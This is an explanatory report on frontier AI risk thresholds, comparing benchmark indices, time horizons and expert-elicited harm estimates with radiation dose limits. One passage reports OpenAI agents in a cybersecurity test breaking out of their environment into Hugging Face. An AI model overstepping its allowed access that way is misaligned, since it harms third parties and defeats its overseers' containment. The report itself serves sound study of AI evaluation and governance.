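Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, expressed the buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company would test at every fourfold increase, and design its tests to give warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase away from being dangerous. If a model narrowly missed triggering the warning, a successor with four times the effective compute would therefore still be below the dangerous level.

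The calculation depends on knowing where the sixfold point lies. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not make such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* specified no multiple and allowed the company to release a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

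Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are also buffers. In its 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for the first cyber level without reaching the level itself. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

The badge reading has a similar safety margin over effective dose, but physicists can calculate its size. An AI developer can measure how far a model's score is from the alert threshold, but not how far that threshold is from a dangerous level of capability.

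Buffers also depend on ability growing gradually. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. The cyber results give this doubt some support. A regulator who had watched only the Zero Energy test would have had no warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run.

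However, a pass-or-fail test will make gradual progress look sudden. To solve a network, a model has to complete a long chain of steps. If an attack takes 30 steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes the attack about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack about 74% of the time. The improvement between the same two models was large but less abrupt on Irregular's tests, which include many separate tasks. In one set of attack scenarios, the average rose from 27% to 59%. The AI Security Institute also noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Testers would get more warning if they recorded success at each step instead of only the outcome, provided that the dangerous ability is built from steps they know how to test.

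### The case for risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a more direct kind of limit in their 2024 paper *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, which has the same title as the later summit summary. A company or regulator would state how much risk is too much. For example, the limit might be that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

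They argued that such thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because harm is what people want to limit. Stelling and colleagues add that a company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the company doesn't state one, but outsiders cannot easily see or criticise an unstated tolerance. If the company stated its tolerance, they could also notice if it was later relaxed.

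The capability threshold that required safeguards for Astra could not be used to determine how effective they had to be, a gap that a risk threshold would fill. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, before counting the separate filters and account checks. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Whether 8.5% is low enough depends on how many people would try, what they could do with the answers and how much damage is tolerable.

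Capability thresholds can also miss harm that comes from a model's behaviour rather than its ability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, its top threshold. The agents were therefore below that threshold, but they still did damage because their environment failed to contain them. OpenAI has since said that it needs an approach that goes beyond its current framework.

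The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, which would require converting evaluation scores into expected harm. Koessler and colleagues accepted this and recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve. They also thought regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

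### Why developers want to keep discretion

Developers say that fixed rules can make testing worse. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that it finished one round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It had used the extra days to get better performance out of the model, which made the results more informative, but the delay still counted as a breach. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

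The ExploitBench result is a stronger argument for the developers. If OpenAI had written a score on that benchmark into its framework, it would have had to rely on a test it suspected the model had already seen. Instead, it could build a new one within weeks. Discretion also allowed it to act on 7 August, before the evidence was complete. Anthropic likewise made clear in version 3.1 of its policy that it may pause development even when its rules do not require it to.

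But a company can use the same freedom to do less. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" at the point where the company might have to stop development, according to Stelling and colleagues. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together without breaking their own rules. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group advises leadership on whether safeguards are adequate, and leadership can reject its advice.

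Anthropic has given some of this power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps govern the company. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the choice of reviewers has required its approval.

The developers' reasons apply much better to tests than to tolerances for harm. A benchmark can go out of date in a few months, so a rule that names one will need frequent revision. The amount of cyberattack damage the public will accept does not change when a model scores 100% on a benchmark, and a company could state a figure for that amount and still be free to change its tests.

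## Can many benchmark scores be combined into one measure of capability?

Effective dose combines the exposure of more than two dozen organs and tissues into one number that a law can limit. Setting a similar limit for AI first requires combining many test scores into one number. Testers currently do this by averaging the scores, estimating an underlying ability that would explain them, or finding the length of task that a model can complete.

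### A weighted average of scores

The simplest method is a weighted average, which resembles the formula for effective dose. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, weights the four categories in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index at 25% each, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, tasks across several business programs (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
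| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, scientific command-line tasks (15%); CritPt v2, hard problems with numerical or symbolic answers (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual recall (15%); HLE-Diamond, reasoning and knowledge questions (10%) |

Most of the tests produce a percentage. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, because judges compare pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25 and adds 3.75 points to the index, while 1,200 adds 5.25.

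Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index in November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the leading scores in June as whole numbers with no margin of error. Some error is unavoidable because several of the tests are short. For a model that solves half of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, or 0.6 points on the index, if the tasks are treated as a random sample of similar ones. A one-point lead, such as Claude Opus 4.8's over GPT-5.5 in June (56 to 55), may therefore mean little.

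The ICRP's organ weights are each organ's share of the harm from radiation, rounded. Artificial Analysis instead chose its test weights to summarise general usefulness, and none of its nine tests is devoted to cyberattacks or biological weapons. One component, worth 5%, rewards a model for declining to answer instead of guessing. A model that cut its rate of false answers on that component from 60% to 10% would add 2.5 points to its overall score without any new knowledge.

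### An ability inferred from the scores

An average is only fair if every model takes the same tests. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams, removes this requirement. Its basic formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the expected score, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the ability that a score implies:

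θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

If a is 1, a score of 82% on a test of difficulty 0 implies an ability of 0 + 1.52, and a score of 18% on a test of difficulty 3 implies an ability of 3 − 1.52. Both are about 1.5, so a good result on the easy test and a poor result on the hard one are evidence of the same ability.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates them together with the abilities from one large table of results. This works because many models have taken some of the same tests. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

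The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal ability, but over a narrower range.

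Epoch AI publishes each model's ECI with a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The two anchor models have no interval because all other models' ECIs are measured relative to theirs. A model receives an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest ECI. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparing models. By contrast, a dose of 20 mSv corresponds to an estimated risk of cancer even if nobody else has been exposed.

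Developers already use this kind of measure. Anthropic included its own version, combining internal and public tests, in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon does have a familiar unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined it as the time that people typically need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

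1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
2. It runs the model six times on each task, with tools such as a command line.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

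METR's curve uses the same item response formula, with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans as its difficulty. METR therefore bases difficulty on human completion times, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the scores of other models.

A model's horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long the model works. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

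The longest horizon in the 2025 paper was around 110 minutes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

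The uncertainty has grown along with the time horizons. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of this interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a far wider range than a calibration laboratory would tolerate for a dosimeter. If the law had set a limit of 20 hours, nobody could have said whether Opus 4.6 complied.

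That interval also leaves out errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for these errors, which widened the intervals by 14%. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the method is much better at measuring the speed of progress than at placing a model above or below a fixed number of hours.

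Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

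People may also compare a score in hours with ordinary work, where models do less well. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own internal work. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated them by converting ECI values into hours, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and when Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard expected of an employee. A legal limit of 40 hours would therefore have to specify the kind of work being measured.

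### Nearly solved tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI says this tends to happen within one to three years. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, took 14 months. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

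Under the item response formula, a benchmark score near 100% gives little information about a model's ability. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the estimated ability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. A one-point error in the score therefore changes the estimate about 17 times as much near the ceiling as it does near 50%.

A score of 97.6% is equivalent to one wrong answer in about 42, which puts the model 3.7 units above the difficulty of the test. With two wrong answers it would be 3.0 units above. With none the formula gives infinity, so Epoch AI caps scores at 99.9% before fitting its index, which corresponds to 6.9 units. For a test of n equally difficult pass-or-fail questions, the standard error of the ability is roughly

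1 / (a × √(n × P × (1 − P)))

With 42 questions, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.3 at a score of 50% and 1.0 at 97.6%. Suppose a regulator set a limit 4 units above the difficulty of FrontierMath Tier 4. A model that scored 97.6% would have an estimated ability 3.7 units above that difficulty, with an approximate 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.7, which includes the limit. The true interval would extend further upwards, because the approximation is poor near the maximum score.

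A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a low limit, but not that it is below a high one, which is what a developer usually wants to prove. For example, METR (2026) chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's ability, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

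A test is most useful for enforcing a limit when a model exactly at the limit would score about 50% on it. Choosing such a test requires knowing which level of ability is dangerous, which requires a way to convert scores to expected harm.

### Steps that all have to succeed

Doses to different organs can be added because each can cause harm on its own. Suppose an exposure gives a worker a 0.1% chance of lung cancer and, separately, a 0.1% chance of colon cancer. The chance of getting at least one is 0.1999%, almost exactly the sum. Averaging test scores would work similarly if each skill gave an attacker a separate small chance of success.

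Many attacks instead need several skills at once. Suppose an attack has three necessary steps, and testers have measured each model's chance of completing each step.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing each step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Chance of completing all three, if the steps are independent | 8% | 22% |
| Highest possible chance of completing all three | 10% | 60% |
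| Chance of success if an expert completes the third step | 81% | 36% |

Model A has the higher average, but Model B is more than twice as likely to complete the attack alone. Item response theory has the same problem. If we model the three steps as equally difficult tests with a slope of 1, it gives Model A an ability of 0.55 and Model B 0.41.

The steps may not be independent, because a model that understands the target well may do better at all of them. That would raise Model B's chance of completing the attack, perhaps to as much as 60%. Model A's chance cannot exceed 10%, because it completes the third step only 10% of the time.

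The order reverses again in the last row, because someone who already knows how to do the third step would get far more help from Model A. A single figure cannot rank the models correctly for both an amateur working alone and a specialist with one gap in their knowledge, so a regulator would have to decide which user the limit is meant to stop.

Testing the whole attack from beginning to end, as the UK's Zero Energy test did, avoids the need to combine results from separate steps. METR's longer tasks also help because they exclude any task that people could easily divide into independent pieces. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. These solutions work for software but not for biological weapons.

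Capability scores also can't be added across models the way doses can be added across exposures. Two doses of 10 mSv make 20 mSv, but two models that each score 30 on the Intelligence Index are not equivalent to one that scores 60.

### Evidence for one general ability

A single index makes most sense if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. The evidence that they do is fairly strong. Models with a higher ECI also have longer time horizons, and the news site Aigazine reports that ECI accounts for 92% of the variation in METR's results. When Epoch AI launched ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

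The prediction for a single model can still be far from the measured value. Aigazine gives a predicted horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measured about five hours, according to Cotra. At 5 points per doubling, that is an error of almost 5 ECI points, a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. ECI and METR's time horizon also partly overlap, because both include software engineering.

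A strong correlation between benchmark scores across models released over several years is weaker evidence than it seems. Newer models have had more computation and better training methods, so they improve on most tests together. Similarly, if a school tested all its pupils from age 5 to 15, the best readers would also tend to run fastest, simply because they were older. The correlation does not show that two models released in the same month with the same ECI are equally good at hacking. Testers have to measure hacking separately to find that out.

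### Dangerous skills that a general index misses

Epoch AI has looked at hacking separately because its general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes a Cyber ECI that adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. An earlier version, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), used about fifteen. In that version, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

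The difference in hacking ability between the two models became clear only after newer, harder benchmarks came out. Some people had argued that the models were about equally good, based on an early version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models already scored close to the maximum.

Cyber ability also involves more than one skill. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. A limit on the Cyber ECI would therefore apply mainly to exploitation, although an attacker also needs a flaw to exploit. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to search for them. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked software library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false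 alarms.

Another reason the Cyber ECI is unsuitable for a limit is that Epoch AI rescales its subject-specific indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If cyber ability grew twice as fast as general ability across all new models, the Cyber ECI would not show it. It can show only that a particular model or family of models is unusually good at cyber tasks for its general level.

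The Intelligence Index is an average, so it also hides large differences between a model's scores in different subjects. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, notes that Mistral Large 4 has an overall score of 26.0 but scores 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. A model with the opposite strengths could have the same overall score.

### When the tests or weights change

The total also depends on how much each category counts. If science had a weight of 40% and the other three categories 20% each, Mistral Large 4 would score 23.4. If knowledge work had the 40% weight instead, the model would score 29.0. A limit of 28 would therefore allow the model under the first weighting and forbid it under the second.

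Changing the tests can have a much larger effect. Aigazine reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 73 on version 3.0 of the Intelligence Index. Version 4.0 replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered, and the two models scored 48 and 51. Both would have exceeded a fixed legal limit of 60 under version 3.0 but not under version 4.0, though neither model had changed.

A regulator would have difficulty converting the limit to the new scale. A limit of 73 on the old scale would become 51 based on GPT-5.2's results, but 48 based on Gemini 3 Pro's. The right conversion depends on which skills the limit is meant to restrict.

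This problem affects the ECI less, because Epoch AI can add a benchmark and estimate its difficulty without changing the scale. But Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new result for one model can slightly shift the values of others. A model just below a limit could cross it without being retested. Epoch AI also says it may revise the two anchor models.

METR's time horizons changed when it enlarged its set of tasks, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days (METR, 2026). *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both sets and found that the differences between them were larger on the new one. If one model's horizon was eight times another's on the old tasks, Costa's estimate implies a ratio of about 12 on the new ones. Converting an old limit to the new tasks by multiplying it by a constant would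 therefore be wrong for some models, though the estimate is based on only seven models and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 18.

The ICRP changes its weighting factors about once in a generation, while Artificial Analysis went through four versions of its index in about a year. A law could name one version and keep it, but models would probably saturate its tests within three years. Alternatively, testers could run a group of older models on each new set of tests and recalculate the limit. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch in METR's scale would take about 31 models run on both the old and new tests. Testers would have to run the older models before developers withdrew them.

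## Can evaluation scores be converted into expected harm?

A limit on expected harm from AI would need a counterpart to the ICRP's weighting factors that converts test scores into harm, but there is no group of exposed people to study. Researchers have instead asked experts what a given score would mean for an attacker, and have begun experiments that could show whether the experts are right.

### Five puzzles and one step of an attack

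SaferAI made an early attempt in March 2025 with *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues). The study examined one step, creating and installing malware, in a hypothetical attack by a criminal group on a large company. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that such a group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI.

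The scores came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It rates each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed with help from an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none harder.

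The experts followed a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) in a two-hour online workshop. They had seven and a half minutes to read about a puzzle and write an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts didn't have to agree. The researchers then averaged the final estimates.

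Nine of the 20 invited experts took part, and two left after an hour. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two for misinterpreting the questions. The estimates for the three hardest puzzles therefore come from five people.

The estimated chance of success rose from 25% to 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The table shows the five experts' average final estimates, by group.

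| Fastest human time | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

If a regulator barred models from raising the chance of success at this step above 45%, the calculation could not show whether a model that solves the whole benchmark complies, because 45% lies inside the range of 40–65%. On the hardest puzzle, everyone in group A gave 70% or more and both experts in group B gave 38%. The average of 58% would put the model over the limit, but only because more of the remaining experts were in group A. With one expert from group A and four from group B, and each group's estimates unchanged, the average would have been just under 45%.

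The regulator could instead be cautious, as the ICRP was with heavy ions, and use the top of the range. The model would then fail, whereas it would pass if the regulator used the bottom. The outcome would depend on how cautious the regulator chose to be, and hardly at all on the experts' estimates.

The two groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have modest technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks, in which many problems interact, are much messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model effectively. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that adding more puzzles of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement.

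Some of the disagreement may have come from the question itself. The experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, and they did not all assume the same answers.

Discussion also made the estimates less independent, so five people who talked in two groups provide less evidence than five who worked alone. On the 244-minute puzzle, for example, group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it.

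*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in frontier AI and attributes this to the speed of technical change. Radiation scientists disagree too, but a United Nations committee reviews the evidence on health effects for the whole field.

### From one step to a year's damage

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

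1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into quantities that somebody could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that bear on how much a model would change each quantity.
5. Ask experts for the value of each quantity at several levels of the indicator, with a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range.
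6. Simulate the scenario many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, which gives a distribution of total damage.

For cyberattacks, the quantities combine as

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four quantities by half, the expected damage would rise about fivefold, to $51 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so if experts' estimates of all four quantities were 50% too high, their estimate of the damage would be about five times too high.

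The experts' ranges affect the result as well as their best guesses. For damage and other quantities with no natural maximum, the method uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely damage is $200,000 and the range is $100,000 to $900,000, the average is $300,000. With the same most likely damage but a range of $150,000 to $300,000, the average is about $208,000.

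### Nine cyber scenarios

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They considered two dozen benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple-choice or because an AI model marked the answers. They kept Cybench and added BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to report them. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the scenarios require, so they had to use hacking scores as a proxy for that ability too.

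The estimates took considerable human effort. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason, and then do a second round after discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

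In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was largest for fraud by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at writing personalised emails and researching victims. A model that solved both benchmarks completely would increase the expected damage further. None of the four quantities in the equation was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios.

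In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average, as shown above. At least part of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the method.

Human and simulated experts can be compared only on the ransomware scenario that the human experts estimated. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these differences multiply, the estimated increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. By comparison, estimates of the harm that alpha particles do to the lungs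 and liver differ by a factor of about two.

The human experts were also inconsistent. One estimated a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. Their uncertainty grew as the imagined model became more capable, and they allowed for a small chance of very large damage, so the average increase in damage was higher than the increase in at least three quarters of the simulations. A regulator would have to specify whether a limit applied to the average or the median, because a model's average could exceed the limit when its median did not.

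Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, though they consider the results useful for setting priorities. Publishing numbers also lets critics identify the estimate they disagree with, which they can't do when a company only calls a risk "significant".

### Estimating damage from an imagined experiment

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related events, as a basis for thresholds. SaferAI had used the same technique for its nine scenarios.

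Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, started from the result of an imagined experiment instead of a benchmark score. Worms are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. The most damaging ones depend on an unusually powerful kind of attack tool, which few people can build. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and skilled forecasters to imagine a study in which frontier AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to build such a tool alone in three months. The question was how much more damage worms would do if anyone could use that AI without safeguards.

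Multiplying separate estimates of attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage gave an increase in expected harm of roughly $1–10 billion a year from the first major attack. Respondents' direct estimates of the total risk rose about three- to fivefold.

Estimating harm directly has an advantage over multiplying separate quantities, because an expert can allow for how one quantity affects another. For example, more criminals will attempt an attack once it becomes profitable, and companies will spend more on defence as their losses grow. SaferAI's equation leaves out both reactions. But a direct estimate gives critics less to check, and two experts who give the same total may have had different attacks in mind.

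Between 17 and 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable middling attackers are. Halstead and Righetti recommend treating the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Nobody will be able to check most of these forecasts, even though many concern 2026. Respondents estimated the damage if AI had stopped improving after the survey, and if a very capable model were available to everyone without safeguards. But AI kept improving, and Claude Mythos, the most capable hacking model when the report came out, was not publicly available without strong safeguards.

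One forecast has already been partly tested. The experts' middle estimate of when AI would give hackers this much help was 2031, and the forecasters' was 2029. After Claude Mythos appeared in 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates "now appear conservative".

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial can test experts' judgement more directly, because it measures a model's effect on its users. Experts have to guess this effect when they have only benchmark scores. In a trial, researchers give one group an AI model and a similar group only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do.

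In early 2025, benchmark scores suggested that AI could greatly help beginners in biology. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether beginners could use that kind of knowledge in a real laboratory.

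The study had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Nobody showed them how to do the tasks, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

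The participants attempted standard laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The main question, registered in advance, was how many would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other results were more favourable to AI. On one core task, growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, although chance could explain the difference. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

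The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The researchers had planned for 75 in each group because they expected far more people to finish.

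### What the forecasters got wrong

Before the results came out, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The 12% prediction was compatible with the result, because the internet group's five successes out of 76 are consistent with a true rate as high as about 15%. The 27% prediction was much too high, because the AI group's four successes out of 77 are consistent with a true rate of at most about 13%.

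A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026), tested beginners on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. The 57 participants answered questions from eight benchmarks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken, beginners with AI outscored the experts.

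| Evidence | Success with AI divided by success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the core laboratory tasks | 2.25 | – |
| Result for the core laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Typical laboratory task, pooled estimate | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |
| Problems at a computer | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |

The two studies used mostly the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A regulator who took the conversion factor from the computer study would assume about three times as much help as one who used the pooled laboratory estimate. This comparison is rough because the participants and the measures of success differed. But the laboratory result is more relevant to a threat that requires hands-on work.

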